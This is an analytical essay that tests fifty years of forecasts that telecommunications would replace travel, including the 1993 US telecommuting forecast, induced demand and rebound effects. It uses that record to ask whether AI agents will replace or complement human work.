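# Will AI agents replace or complement human work? A test against fifty years of forecasts that telecommunications would replace travel

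## The question and the terms it needs

Since the 1960s, researchers and planners have studied whether telephones, computers and video links could replace trips to offices, shops and meetings, and so reduce traffic and save fuel. Economists and policymakers now ask a similar question about whether AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction) will replace human work or lead to more of it. The travel question is half a century older, so researchers can use forecasts, trials and national statistics to compare what people expected with what happened.

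In the United States, driving grew alongside the telecommunications that were forecast to replace travel. The transport researcher Patricia Mokhtarian compared the two in *Wenn die Telekommunikation den Verkehr so gut ersetzen kann* (2020), the German translation of a 2009 article. The average American made 1,484 telephone calls in 1984 and 1,781 in 2004, a rise of 20%. Over the same period, the share of households using the internet rose from almost none to 70%. Yet the average driver covered 10,288 miles in 1983 and 13,785 in 2001, a rise of 34%. In the country's 437 urban areas, the time each traveller lost to congestion rose from 14 hours in 1982 to 37 hours in 2004. Mokhtarian had already pointed out in *Now That Travel Can Be Virtual, Will Congestion Virtually Disappear?* (1997) that fax machines and personal computers were everywhere and the roads were more congested than ever.

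These figures do not show that telecommunications caused the extra driving. Incomes, fuel prices and the layout of suburbs also affect how much people drive, and driving might have grown even faster without the telephone and the internet. But anyone who expected total travel to fall as telecommunications became cheaper and better was wrong about those two decades.

*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, traces most of the disagreement about AI and jobs to two disputes, over how quickly AI will improve and employers will adopt it, and over how much new work it will create for people. Travel researchers divide their problem in nearly the same way. According to Mokhtarian, in *Telecommunications and Travel*, a forecaster has to work out how many people will use a technology, how intensively and for how long, and only then how it will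 affect their travel. A technology that replaces many trips per user has little effect on road traffic if few people use it.

AI agents already do paid work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that public models are quickly getting better at the skills that matter for AI research and development, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agents join staff chats and schedule meetings. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August 2026 there were six hours of interactive agent work for every hour employees worked. Companies that build agents use them unusually heavily, so this ratio does not describe a typical workplace.

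### Derived demand

Economists call demand "derived" when people want a thing for what it makes possible. Demand for most travel is derived. A commuter drives to an office because the job is there, and would usually be happy to arrive without the drive. Demand for labour is also derived. A restaurant hires a cook because diners want meals, and a law firm hires junior lawyers because clients want contracts.

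Knowing that a good substitute exists is not enough to predict how much people will keep using the original. A video link can make a particular trip unnecessary, but the total number of trips also depends on how many people want to deal with one another, which the link may change. Similarly, an agent may draft a contract that a junior lawyer would have drafted, but the demand for lawyers' hours still depends on how many contracts clients want at the new price and how much of each one a lawyer still has to handle.

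Neither travel nor labour fits the definition perfectly. People also travel for variety, exercise or a change of scene, although Mokhtarian thinks these motives probably add little to everyday travel. Tawil mentions a continuing preference for humans in certain roles. If a client specifically wants a human therapist, the human is part of what they are buying, so a machine that gave identical advice would be a different product.

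### Substitution, complementarity, modification and neutrality

*A Taxonomy of Leisure Activities* (Mokhtarian, Salomon and Handy, 2004) describes four ways that information and communication technology can affect travel. The same four categories apply to AI and work.

| Relationship | Meaning | Example from travel | Example from work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | More use of one thing leads to less use of another | A video call replaces a trip to a meeting | An agent answers a billing query that a clerk would have answered |
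| Complementarity | More use of one thing leads to more use of another | A telephone call to an old friend leads to a visit | An agent finds faults in old software, and the firm pays an engineer to repair them |
| Modification | The trip or task still takes place, but its time, route, destination or content changes | A driver hears of a traffic jam by telephone and takes another road | A programmer spends the day checking an agent's code instead of writing code |
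| Neutrality | More use of one thing leaves use of the other unchanged | Someone watches an online lecture on an evening they would have spent at home anyway | An agent translates a newsletter that nobody would have paid a translator to translate |

*Relationships Between U.S. Consumer Expenditures on Communications and Travel* (Choo, Lee and Mokhtarian, 2006) describes two forms of complementarity, called enhancement and efficiency. In enhancement, telecommunications directly prompt travel, as when someone reads about a town online and wants to see it. In efficiency, telecommunications help the transport network run better, so journeys become quicker or cheaper and people make more of them. Applied to work, an agent that finds new customers for a sales team would be an example of enhancement. An agent that halves an architect's paperwork would be an example of efficiency if the lower price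 of a design brings in clients who would otherwise have done without an architect.

Modification is the hardest of the four to count because its classification depends on the measure. In an example from Mokhtarian and colleagues, a call to a mobile phone prompts a driver to change route. The number of trips stays the same but the distance changes, so in miles the call has either added travel or replaced some. The same difficulty arises constantly with work. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) takes from cognitive systems engineering, a branch of safety science, the idea that automation gives people a different kind of work, some of it entirely new, rather than simply less to do. At Anthropic, Wilmers and colleagues found employees turning to what they call "meta-work", which means building tools that make the agents' activity visible and monitoring that activity.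 Someone who moves from writing code to meta-work at the same weekly hours has lost no work if we count total hours, but the agent has replaced them entirely if we count only hours spent writing code.

"Neutrality" can also mean that large effects cancel out. The net effect is the number of added trips minus the number of replaced ones. *Telecommunications -- Transportation Interaction Model* defines net substitution as telecommunications saving more miles of travel than they stimulate, and net stimulation as the reverse. Its diagram shows saved and stimulated travel as equal, but this is an arbitrary assumption, since there were no data on both for a whole economic region. A net effect of zero means something different for work than for travel. If one household drives less and another drives more, traffic is the same and probably nobody minds. If billing clerks lose their jobs while software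 firms hire an equal number of engineers, total employment is also the same, but the clerks may be unable to become engineers.

### One trip, one person, the whole system

The four relationships can hold at different levels, and the effect can be positive at one level and negative at the next. Telecommuting, which means using telecommunications to work at home or at a nearby centre instead of travelling to the usual workplace, is an example. If an accountant who lives 15 miles from the office starts to work at home on Fridays, the effect on that one commute is substitution, which removes 30 miles of driving.

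Working from home on Fridays may change the accountant's travel for the whole week. *The Substitution and Generation Effects of Information Technologies on Mobility* gives the example of shopping that used to be a stop on the commute and now needs its own trip. If that trip is six miles, the weekly saving falls to 24 miles. If having no commute on Fridays then persuades the accountant to move five miles further out, the four remaining commutes grow by a total of 40 miles a week, and the accountant drives 16 miles a week more than before telecommuting. Telecommuting also affects people who have never done it. For example, other drivers may fill the road space the accountant leaves on Friday mornings.

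The same levels apply to work. If an agent cuts an accountant's time on a tax return from five hours to two, that task takes three fewer hours of human work. The accountant may still work a full 40-hour week, completing 20 returns instead of eight, so the hours worked per person don't change. The effect on accountants as a group depends on how many returns clients order. If they order two and a half times as many, the work takes as many accountants as before. If they order fewer than that, some accountants have to find other work, even if the rest are fully busy.

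Energy economists make a related distinction between direct, indirect and economy-wide effects when they study why efficient machines save less energy than engineers expect. The owner of an efficient air conditioner may run it for longer because each hour costs less, which is a direct effect. The owner may also spend the money saved on other things that use energy, which is an indirect effect. The economy-wide effect develops over years, as cheaper energy makes new lines of business worthwhile. Mokhtarian applies the same distinction to telecommunications and travel.

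A study that covers only one level can therefore be accurate and still be a poor guide to the next. Mokhtarian writes that researchers have come to expect substitution mostly among the short-term, direct effects within a study's scope, and complementarity among the long-term, indirect effects outside it. This pattern may not always hold, and it is hard to test because longer-term and wider effects have more possible causes.

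### Jobs, wages and labour's share of income

When people say that AI will raise or lower "labour demand", they may mean any of three things. The first is the amount of work people do, measured in jobs or hours. The second is what an hour of that work earns. The third is labour's share of income, which is the part of an economy's total income that goes to workers as pay and benefits rather than to the owners of machines, software, land and companies.

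The number of jobs, wages and labour's share of income can move separately. A firm might have an income of $10 million a year and employ 100 people at $50,000 each, so that labour receives half. It then brings in agents, doubles its income to $20 million, and employs 110 people at $60,000 each. Jobs are up by 10% and wages by 20%, but the wage bill is only $6.6 million, so labour's share has fallen to 33%.

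Even the number of jobs and the hours worked can change separately, if employers keep all their staff and shorten the week. A rise in productivity, or output per worker, does not imply a rise in any of the three. In Tawil's supermarket example, four self-service kiosks supervised by one employee replace four cashiers. Output per worker rises and the number of jobs falls, because the kiosks create too little new work for the cashiers who have left. The example doesn't cover the pay of the remaining employee, which could rise or fall. In Tawil's other example, wages and employment both fell in hand-weaving after the mechanised loom spread.

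Shares and totals can be confused in travel too. *A Typology of Relationships Between Telecommunications And Transportation* proposes that "communication breeds communication": as communicating gets easier, one mode may take a larger share from another while the absolute amount of every mode increases. On that view, travel could lose share to the telephone every year even as people travelled more. Someone who looked only at shares would see substitution and miss the growth in travel. Claims that AI is "taking over" a rising fraction of tasks need the same care, since that fraction does not measure how many hours people are working.

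### Kinds of evidence

Forecasts are evidence of what informed people expected and why. Once enough time has passed, we can score them, and the mistakes are often more useful than the score because they show which part of the reasoning failed. We can use theory to work out when a substitute reduces the total and when it does not, but we need measurements to know how large the effects are.

Those measurements come from studies that differ in scope. Mokhtarian sorts the travel research into studies of a single application such as telecommuting, studies that follow most or all of people's communication and travel, and studies of whole sectors of an economy. Researchers running a pilot project, at the narrow end, compare telecommuters' trips before and after they start telecommuting, which measures the direct effect well. But the participants are often volunteers, and the project may end before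 anyone moves house. Household surveys also cover people's other trips, but someone with a busy life may both telephone and travel a lot without either causing the other. National data include everybody and every indirect effect, but they also reflect every change in income, prices and population over the same years, which analysts have to separate out with statistics.

The COVID-19 pandemic was a different kind of test because millions of people began working and meeting by video link within weeks, whether or not they would have chosen to. This removes much of the problem with volunteers. But the pandemic also closed offices, shops and borders and made travel dangerous. The months of lockdown are therefore weak evidence about the effect of video links alone, and the years after the restrictions ended are more informative.

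Research on AI and work has close counterparts to most of these. An experiment that gives an AI system to some workers and not others resembles a pilot project, with the advantage that researchers can assign the system at random. Payroll records and national employment figures are as broad as national travel data, and they make it just as hard to separate one cause from another. Some research also uses interviews, such as Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which draws on 66 of them at 58 companies that use its models. Interviews can reveal how a manager has rearranged jobs, which payroll records do not show. But Anthropic sells AI and was interviewing its own customers, so the interviews left out companies that had tried AI and given it up, or had never bought it.

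## Forecasts that telecommunications would replace travel, and what happened

In 1879, three years after Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone, the London press was suggesting that it would save people journeys. That suggestion is too vague to test. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Transportation Implications of Telecommuting* (1993) retells a more exact example from 1950, in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener described how an architect living in Europe could supervise a building site in the United States by facsimile, without crossing the Atlantic. The example shows what one architect could do but gives no estimate of how many would do it.

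Many later figures have the same limitation. Some are estimates of potential, meaning how much travel telecommunications could replace if everyone able to use them did so. Others are predictions of how much travel telecommunications will replace by a certain date. If the amount replaced turns out to be lower than the figure, a prediction was wrong, but an estimate of potential may still be right.

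### What telecommunications could replace

Jack Nilles, a former NASA engineer, coined the word "telecommuting" in 1973 at the University of Southern California. The oil embargo made fuel scarce that year, and people in American cities were already worried about traffic and smog. Nilles mainly had satellite offices in mind, rather than working at home. According to CityLab's *The Invention of Telecommuting*, firms would break up their city-centre headquarters into these smaller offices, and clerical workers would report to the one closest to home.

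With a grant from the National Science Foundation, Nilles's team tried the idea at the local division of a large insurance company. The team had listed many things that might go wrong, including a collapse in productivity. According to Nilles, in *The Original Report*, none of them happened, but the company's president still ended the programme after the research phase because it was too radical. Thirty years later the company was offering telecommuting again. Nilles was judging his own trial, but even a sceptic can accept his account of the president's decision, since it is less flattering than the rest.

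The team's final report, *Telecommunications-Transportation Tradeoffs* (Nilles, Carlson and colleagues, 1974), judged telecommuting by three criteria: economic benefits, adequate technology, and whether people could communicate well enough at a distance, both in meaning and psychologically. The team concluded that existing and near-term technology gave organisations a sound economic basis for decentralising, which is a claim about potential. In their 1976 book, *The Telecommunications-Transportation Tradeoff*, they also imagined commuters with more time for their families and offices within walking or cycling distance, but called some of these ideas "quite speculative".

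Richard Harkness of the Stanford Research Institute studied telecommunications as a replacement for travel in a 1977 technology assessment, which works out what would follow if a technology came into wide use. The results depend on how much use the analyst assumes, so they also describe potential effects.

In the same decade, Charles Lathey estimated that telecommunications could replace about 16% of vehicle travel in the United States. He divided vehicle miles by purpose, estimated the replaceable fraction of each, and multiplied the two. *Computers and the Conservation of Energy* (Croll, 2010) reproduces the calculation.

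| Purpose of travel | Share of all vehicle miles | Fraction that telecommunications could replace | Result, as a share of all vehicle miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earning a living | 42% | 24% | 10% |
| Family business | 19% | 20% | 4% |
| Education and civic life | 3% | 25% | 1% |
| Social life and recreation | 21% | 5% | 1% |
| Transport of goods | 15% | Not studied | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 16% |

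Most of the total comes from work travel, so it depends heavily on the 24% in the first row. Other estimates were higher. Croll cites a survey of 6,400 face-to-face meetings in the British civil service, which found that only a third needed people to be in the same room. But Croll points out that people often travel to keep up friendly business relations or simply to be seen, so a civil servant who could settle everything on the agenda by telephone might still prefer to go.

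To turn Lathey's 16% into a prediction, a forecaster would have to estimate how much of the replaceable travel people would give up. If they gave up a quarter of it, the saving would be 4%, before counting any new trips.

### From potential to prediction

In *The Third Wave* (1980), the futurist Alvin Toffler expected millions of jobs to move out of factories and offices and back into the home. Other writers in the 1970s and 1980s expected a large part of the workforce to work at home by the end of the century. The U.S. Department of Transportation noted in 1993 that many of these predictions had shrunk from year to year.

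By then, people were citing figures whose origins were hard to find. Ilan Salomon, a transport researcher at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, investigated one of them for a 1991 conference on telecommuting, a published forecast that telecommuting might replace 12% of all trips. The forecast cited three sources, and Mokhtarian (1996) recounts in *The information highway* what Salomon found when he checked them. One source contained no explicit forecast of replaced trips. Another relied on three further studies, at least one of which had no numerical forecast either, and it included important qualifications that the later forecasters ignored.

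A rough calculation would also have raised doubts about the 12%. Commuting made up only 26.3% of American trips at the time. To remove 12% of all trips by cutting commutes alone, telecommuting would have had to eliminate nearly half of them, equivalent to every worker staying home more than two days a week.

Claims about productivity had the same problem. At the same conference, Nilles speculated about the origin of the claim that telecommuting makes workers 20% more productive. Salomon later tried and failed to find the source of a brochure's claim of 200%. Mokhtarian suggested that the figure might originally have been 20.0%, and that someone had lost the decimal point.

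Meanwhile, governments set targets that relied partly on telecommuting. Southern California's 1989 air quality plan aimed to cut work trips by 30% by 2010 through telecommuting and alternative work schedules. Washington State told local authorities to plan for 35% fewer commuting miles by 1999 than in 1992. Targets like these are poor evidence of what anyone expected, because they express what officials wanted.

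### The US government's forecast of 1993

In April 1993, the U.S. Department of Transportation published a study of telecommuting that Congress had requested. Its forecast is unusually easy to check because the department included its definitions, calculations and yearly figures.

The department counted only employees who telecommuted during normal business hours. It left out the self-employed, people who took work home in the evening, and field staff such as travelling sales representatives. It estimated, mainly from a commercial telephone survey, that there were 2.0 million telecommuters in 1992, or 1.6% of the labour force.

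The department estimated that far more people could telecommute. It classed 56% of the labour force as information workers, people who mainly create, process or distribute information, and assumed that four in five of them could telecommute at least part of the time. That gave 57.7 million potential telecommuters, or 45% of the labour force. Only 3.5% of those 57.7 million people were telecommuting.

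The department used Nilles's projection of 15 million telecommuters by 2002 as its upper forecast, which required growth of 22% a year for a decade. The department thought this might be unrealistic and halved the projection to get a lower forecast of 7.5 million, which therefore had no separate evidence behind it.

| | 1992 | Forecast for 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Telecommuters | 2.0 million | 7.5–15 million |
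| Share of the labour force | 1.6% | 5.2–10.4% |
| Share of telecommuters using telework centres | 1% | 50% |
| Days of telecommuting per week | 1–2 | 3–4 |
| Vehicle miles saved per year | 3.7 billion | 17.6–35.1 billion |

Telework centres were offices near where people lived, equipped for the staff of one or several employers. The department expected them to suit managers who disliked supervising people who worked at home. In California's pilot project, half of the state employees who could telecommute had jobs that seemed suitable only for a centre. The department also thought that people would work more of the week at a centre than at home, so its forecast of three to four days depended partly on the centres being built and filled.

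To calculate the miles saved, the department multiplied the number of telecommuters by the days they telecommuted each week, by the distance saved each day, and by 48 working weeks. A day at home saved the average round trip of 21.4 miles. A day at a centre saved only 12.4 miles, because the telecommuter still travelled nine miles there and back. The department then took 73.2% of the total to allow for commuters who did not drive alone. Someone who worked at home two days a week would save about 1,500 vehicle miles a year.

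Even the upper forecast would have cut national traffic only slightly. Niles (2000), in *Telecommunications, Telecommuting, and Travel*, restated the forecast as a cut of 2.3% to 4.5% in commuting travel and 0.7% to 1.4% in all vehicle miles travelled (VMT). The department assumed that car travel would otherwise grow by 3.7% a year, or about 60 billion miles in 1993. Driving would therefore still have increased, because the largest forecast saving, after ten years of rapid growth in telecommuting, would have offset only about seven months of that growth.

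The savings were also gross figures. The department assumed that telecommuters would not make new trips or move further from work, and that other drivers would not take their place on the road. It had some grounds for ruling out new trips, since early pilot projects had found no increase in them. It was much less sure about other drivers, because bus passengers and people in car pools might start driving alone once traffic eased. The department named this latent demand among the largest uncertainties in its estimates.

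It also left out the effect of reduced congestion, which could have made the savings larger. During the 1984 Olympic Games in Los Angeles, a 7% fall in traffic cut congestion by 60%, so removing a few cars from a crowded road can save time and fuel for everyone still on it. But if new drivers take their place, this benefit disappears along with the saving in miles.

In a follow-up analysis in 1994, the Department of Energy allowed for longer commutes and for new traffic filling the road space that telecommuters freed. If these effects cancelled half of the saving, for example, 15 million telecommuters would save only as much as the original calculation had estimated for 7.5 million. Mokhtarian, who cited the department's work in 1996, expected some savings "at the margin" but thought that opposing effects might completely outweigh them.

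### The number of telecommuters

Whether the forecast of 7.5 to 15 million telecommuters came true depends on who counts as a telecommuter. Niles cites a survey for a trade body, the International Telework Association and Council, which put the number telecommuting from home at 19.6 million in 1999. By that count, the country had passed the top of the forecast range three years early.

The Census Bureau reported much lower figures. It asks people how they usually got to work in the previous week, and "worked from home" is one of the answers. In 2000 only 3.2% of workers gave that answer, and that figure includes self-employed people whom the Department of Transportation had excluded. If the 1993 forecast had been right, 3.7 to 7.4 million employees would have been working at home about three days a week by 2002. Those employees alone would have made up 2.6% to 5.2% of the labour force.

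Both counts can be accurate. The trade body may count someone who works from home every Friday as a telecommuter, while the Census Bureau counts the same person as a commuter. The number of telecommuters did reach the forecast, but most of them telecommuted only occasionally.

The Census Bureau's question gives the longest series. The figures for 1980 and 2000 come from CityLab, and most of the recent ones come from *Telework and Changing Travel Patterns* (2026), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Founder Reports' *Where Americans are still working from home* (2026) adds the 2023 figure and the newest one, which the Census Bureau released in October 2026.

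| Year | Share of US workers working mainly at home | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | About 2.3% | CityLab |
| 2000 | 3.2% | CityLab |
| Mid-2010s | 4.5% | CityLab |
| 2019 | 5.7% | GAO |
| 2021 | 17.9% | GAO |
| 2023 | 13.8% | Founder Reports |
| 2024 | 13.3% | GAO |
| 2025 | 12.9% | Founder Reports |

The share rose by about three and a half percentage points in the 39 years to 2019, and then by twelve points in two years. On this measure, working at home did not reach the upper forecast for 2002 (10.4% of the labour force) until the pandemic, nearly two decades late. Niles came close to describing how this might happen when he noted in 2000 that telecommunications had kept part of commerce running when earthquakes, hurricanes and blizzards stopped people from travelling.

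Newer surveys use other definitions, and their results look much higher:

- The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 22.4% of people at work in 2025 teleworked for at least some of their hours, and 10.5% for all of them.
- Axios' *Remote work continues to thrive* (2026) reports from the American Time Use Survey that 35% did some or all of their work at home in 2025, up from 24% in 2019.
- Barrero, Bloom and Davis, in *Work from Home Rate*, count days instead of people. In March 2026, Americans worked about 27% of full paid days at home.

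The three sources would count an employee who works at home on Tuesdays and Thursdays differently. The Census Bureau would normally count this person as a commuter, the Bureau of Labor Statistics would count a teleworker, and Barrero and colleagues would count two days out of five. Comparing the 5.7% for 2019 with the 35% for 2025, which come from different series, would suggest that working at home grew sixfold, but neither series tripled over those years.

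The share of workers who could telecommute has turned out a little lower than the department thought. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *36.9 percent of wage and salary workers could work at home* puts it at 36.9% in 2024–25, while the department assumed 45% of the labour force for 1992, though the two figures cover slightly different groups. The main change is in the proportion of those who could telecommute that actually do, which has risen from about one in 28 in 1992 to more than half now.

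It is too early to judge one part of Nilles's projection, that telecommuting would level off around 2030 at 60% to 70% of information workers. That would be roughly 36% to 42% of the labour force if the department's forecast of the number of information workers was right. In 2025, 22.4% teleworked, well below that range.

### Place, days per week and miles driven

The forecast that half of all telecommuters would use telework centres was badly wrong. In the mid-1990s, Mokhtarian was directing a project to set up and evaluate 12 centres in California. Centres open for more than six months were on average about 17% full. That figure overstates their success because it leaves out centres that had already closed, as many did when their subsidies ended. Nilles's original plan had included offices close to home, but telecommuters mostly worked from home.

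The forecast of three to four days a week was also wrong for 2002. Niles described the typical telecommuter in 2000 as an office employee who worked at home no more than two days a week. The forecast seems to fit 2025 much better, when teleworkers averaged 26.5 hours of telework a week, or a little over three eight-hour days, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *People who teleworked or worked at home for pay*. But nearly half of them did all their work remotely, averaging 37.0 hours a week, while the rest averaged 17.3 hours of telework, or about two days.

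The forecast of miles saved is the hardest to check because nobody can observe trips that people did not make. One way to test it is to put the later numbers into the department's formula. Mokhtarian and colleagues estimated that Californian telecommuters worked remotely 1.2 days a week in 1991. If the 19.6 million telecommuters of 1999 worked remotely as often, they saved about 17.7 billion vehicle miles a year, almost exactly the lower forecast for 2002. There were more telecommuters than the department expected, but they worked remotely less often, so the two errors largely cancelled out.

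This is still a gross saving, and it relies on a generous count of telecommuters. A later statistical study of national data estimated that telecommuting reduced VMT by 0.8% or less, which is also near the bottom of the forecast range. Mokhtarian and colleagues estimated that telecommuting saved half a per cent of California's VMT in 1991, which is too little to detect in traffic counts. The Department of Transportation warned in 1993 that the effects would probably be impossible to measure directly.

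The cautious forecasters did well. The department stressed that its estimates were highly uncertain and quoted Nilles's view that it was too early for definitive forecasts. In 2000 Niles expected the reduction in traffic to stay small and growth in travel to far exceed it. In 1996 Mokhtarian calculated that if telecommuting grew four- to sixfold, to between 25% and 35% of California's workforce, and nothing else changed, the fuel saving would reach only 2% to 3%. She expected even less in practice, because the first telecommuters lived about twice as far from work as other employees, and later ones would have shorter commutes to give up.

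## Why a working substitute can leave travel growing

The 1993 federal forecast left out telecommuters' new trips and house moves, and the drivers who might take their place on the road. Researchers have since found many more reasons why total travel can stay the same or grow even when a substitute works. In the 2009 article, Mokhtarian gives twelve reasons why information and communication technology had not reduced travel, but also four reasons to expect some replacement.

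She calls five of the twelve reasons passive, because they explain why technology often fails to remove a trip. The other seven, which she calls active, explain how it adds travel. Many of these ideas were already more than 30 years old, but most had been speculation until shortly before she wrote. She collected the evidence for them.

The passive reasons cannot make travel grow. If only a tenth of trips had a remote version that people wanted, telecommunications could still cut travel by up to a tenth. Any growth would have to come from something else, such as higher incomes or a larger population. Telecommunications increase travel only if they add more trips than they remove.

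### Trips that telecommunications leave in place

Many activities have no remote version. A hairdresser has to be with the customer, a plumber has to go to the leaking pipe, and food has to reach the people who eat it. Surgeons can operate some instruments remotely, but a medical team usually still has to be with the patient.

People may be unable to use a remote version even when one exists. In 2009 a typical professional association offered no way to attend its meetings by video, and many areas had no online grocery delivery. Some people could not get broadband, and others could not afford the equipment or did not know how to use it. Better technology weakens this reason more directly than any of the others.

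People also turn down remote alternatives that work. A conference lets them see friends, get away from their routine and build relationships. An office offers chance encounters, visibility to management and an escape from housework. In 1996 Mokhtarian doubted that people would hear the same inside information from strangers as from contacts they had carefully cultivated.

Some people like the journey itself. *If telecommunication is such a great substitute for travel* (Mokhtarian, 2016) lists curiosity, independence and status among their motives. In an earlier study, Mokhtarian and Salomon found that workers who valued their commute highly were considerably less willing to telecommute. A liking for travel can therefore stop people from giving up trips they already make.

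Finally, much remote activity doesn't replace a trip. Many people who take an online course would otherwise take no course, and hardly anyone would deliver the contents of most e-mails in person. According to *Expansion of Relationships*, the fastest-growing uses of videoconferencing were meetings that nobody would have travelled to, because the trip would have been too expensive, too impractical or against the rules. The number of video calls is therefore a poor measure of replaced travel, since a company that holds 1,000 video meetings a year may have replaced anywhere from no trips to 1,000.

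This leaves the activities that people can do remotely, want to do remotely and would otherwise have travelled for. Mokhtarian reasoned that this group was relatively small, but she did not measure it.

### Travel that telecommunications add

Telecommunications can save time or money that people then spend on other trips. Researchers did not find this to any significant extent with telecommuting, though its early critics expected it. According to Mokhtarian, many telecommuters seem to get their fill of travel on the days they commute, and hardly go out on the days they work at home. Some move an errand from the weekend to a weekday, which adds no travel. Their new trips are often short and outside the rush hour, and some are on foot or by bicycle.

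She had less evidence for other technologies. She thought it very likely that companies spend some of the money they save through teleconferencing on trips to new business partners. Shoppers who save money by buying online may spend it on more goods, which somebody has to make and deliver. Surveys are bad at detecting such effects because the people involved may not notice the connection. For example, a manager visiting a new client may not know that savings from earlier video calls funded the trip.

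Some researchers went further and proposed that everyone has a fixed travel budget of about 1.1 hours a day. If that were true, telecommuters would spend every minute they saved on other travel. In an introduction to her research programme at the University of California, Davis, Mokhtarian calls the fixed budget a myth. She suggests that people instead aim for a travel time that varies, which fits better with telecommuters who stay in on the days they work from home.

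Three of the active reasons concern travel that becomes cheaper, faster or less tedious:

- **Cheaper tickets and rooms.** Someone who finds a bargain online may be able to afford a second holiday, or a flight to Brazil instead of one to Boston.
- **More efficient transport.** Navigation systems, coordinated traffic signals and electronic tolls let a road carry more cars without slowing them down. Hauliers who track their goods can deliver them more cheaply, which lowers prices and increases the quantity that people buy.
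- **More useful travel time.** A commuter with a laptop may choose a long train ride over a shorter drive, and a sales representative who can stay in touch with the office may visit more clients.

Economic theory predicts more travel in each case, but the evidence on travel time was thin. Researchers had found that commuters who listen to music feel more positive about their journeys. Those commuters may care more about comfort than speed, though, and people who enjoy a journey don't necessarily make it longer.

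Messages can also cause trips directly. In one of the first telephone calls, Alexander Graham Bell asked his assistant to come and see him. A doctor who examines distant patients by video may find illnesses that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, and send the patients to a city hospital for treatment. At a videoconference that Mokhtarian studied in 1988, each participant travelled less far than usual, but so many extra people came that the total distance rose. Such cases can't show whether messages cause more trips than they replace.

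Over decades, telecommunications also change where business takes place. The telegraph made it cheaper to find customers and agree prices at a distance, so firms could sell in markets that had been too far away, and they had to ship more goods there. Mokhtarian considers it undisputed that modern networks promote global trade and that global trade creates travel and freight. The size of the effect is much less certain, because cheaper shipping and lower tariffs have also increased trade.

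The last active reason is that firms and households with less need to be close together can spread out to places where land is cheaper, and people in less dense areas travel further. But suburbs were already spreading before the internet, and telecommunications can also help people and firms cluster. Mokhtarian thought it difficult, and perhaps pointless, to work out how much of the spread was due to technology.

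Energy economists call an offsetting increase like this "rebound", or "backfire" when it is larger than the original saving. The possibility of backfire also comes up in debates about AI and work.

### One commuter's week

A made-up example shows how a large saving can disappear. A commuter drives 20 miles on each of five days, then starts working at home on two of them.

| Change | Calculation | Miles per week |
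|---|---|---|
| Before telecommuting | 5 × 20 | 100 |
| Two days a week at home | 3 × 20 | 60 |
| Two new errands of 5 miles each | 60 + 10 | 70 |
| A move that lengthens the daily commute to 30 miles | (3 × 30) + 10 | 100 |

The errands use up only a quarter of the 40 miles saved, and the move uses up the rest. How far telecommuters can move before the saving disappears depends on how many days they work at home. Leaving errands aside, someone who works at home one day a week loses the whole saving when the commute becomes 25% longer. The threshold is 67% for two days at home and 150% for three.

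The saving also depends on why the commuter moved. With telecommuting, the car travels 100 miles a week, including errands, whatever the reason for the move. If the commuter moved because of telecommuting, the total would also have been 100 miles without it, so the saving is zero. If the commuter would have moved anyway, five 30-mile commutes would have come to 150 miles, so telecommuting saves 50 miles a week.

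The long commutes of the first telecommuters were not necessarily the result of such moves. Mokhtarian cites research on California state employees in which most of the evidence suggested that telecommuters had taken on long commutes for other reasons, and then telecommuted to cope with them. They also telecommuted often enough that they commuted no further in total than colleagues who did not. The errands and the move in the example are therefore possible, but neither was typical of the telecommuters researchers had studied by 2009. Mokhtarian thought that moving needed more research.

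### How the road fills up again

Even if a telecommuter doesn't move house or run extra errands, other drivers may use the road space they free up. This is induced demand, the extra use that appears when something becomes cheaper, faster or easier. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) explains that a major road expansion can change people's routes, departure times, means of transport, destinations and number of trips.

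The economist Anthony Downs called the quickest of these adjustments "triple convergence". In *Why Traffic Congestion Is Here to Stay... and Will Get Worse*, Downs (2004) imagines a jammed commuter motorway that doubles in capacity overnight. The next day, traffic flows freely. But as word spreads, drivers who used to set off early or late return to the peak hour, others switch from different roads, and some train and bus passengers start to drive. Before long, the motorway is as jammed as before.

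Downs expected the same thing to happen if more people telecommuted. As soon as traffic moved faster at the peak, people would switch to driving then from other times, routes and means of transport. The change would still have benefits, because more people could travel when they want to, the peak may be shorter and other routes may be less crowded. Total mileage also need not return to its old level. A driver who sets off at 8:00 instead of 6:30 makes the peak more crowded but drives no further, whereas a former train passenger adds a whole car journey.

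Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, used data from 228 American metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003 to estimate the percentage increase in interstate driving caused by a 1% increase in the total length of interstate lanes. Simply comparing areas could mislead, because traffic may also affect where governments build. If they build where they expect traffic to grow, roads will appear to cause traffic that would have come anyway. If they build to help declining areas, the effect of roads will look too small.

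To deal with this, Duranton and Turner used three old maps, which showed explorers' routes from 1835 to 1850, railways in 1898, and the government's 1947 plan for the interstate network. All three help predict how much interstate an area has today, because builders followed much of the plan and often reused older routes. But explorers and railway companies could not have foreseen how much people would drive in the 1980s. The two economists looked only at the differences in road space that the maps predicted, and allowed for population and geography, which let them separate the effect of roads on traffic from the effect of traffic on roads.

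Their preferred estimate is 1.03, with a margin of error of about 0.2, so 10% more interstate capacity leads to roughly 10% more driving on interstates. Following each area over time gave 1.00, a plain comparison between areas gave 0.86, and the explorers' routes alone gave 0.75. For other major urban roads, the old maps were of little use, and plain comparisons gave 0.67 to 0.89.

Duranton and Turner also estimated where the extra driving comes from.

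| Source of the extra driving on interstates | Share of the increase |
|---|---|
| Households that drive more | 9–39% |
| Lorries | 19–29% |
| People who move to the area | 5–21% |
| Drivers who switch from other roads | 0–10% |

These ranges are wide enough that the four sources could account for anywhere from a third to almost all of the increase. Even so, few of the extra miles seem to have shifted from other roads, so most are new driving.

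Road building explains only a small part of the growth in American driving between 1983 and 2003. In the average metropolitan area, interstate capacity grew by 12% over those years, while driving on interstates more than doubled. If driving rises in proportion to capacity, the new lanes account for about an eighth of that growth.

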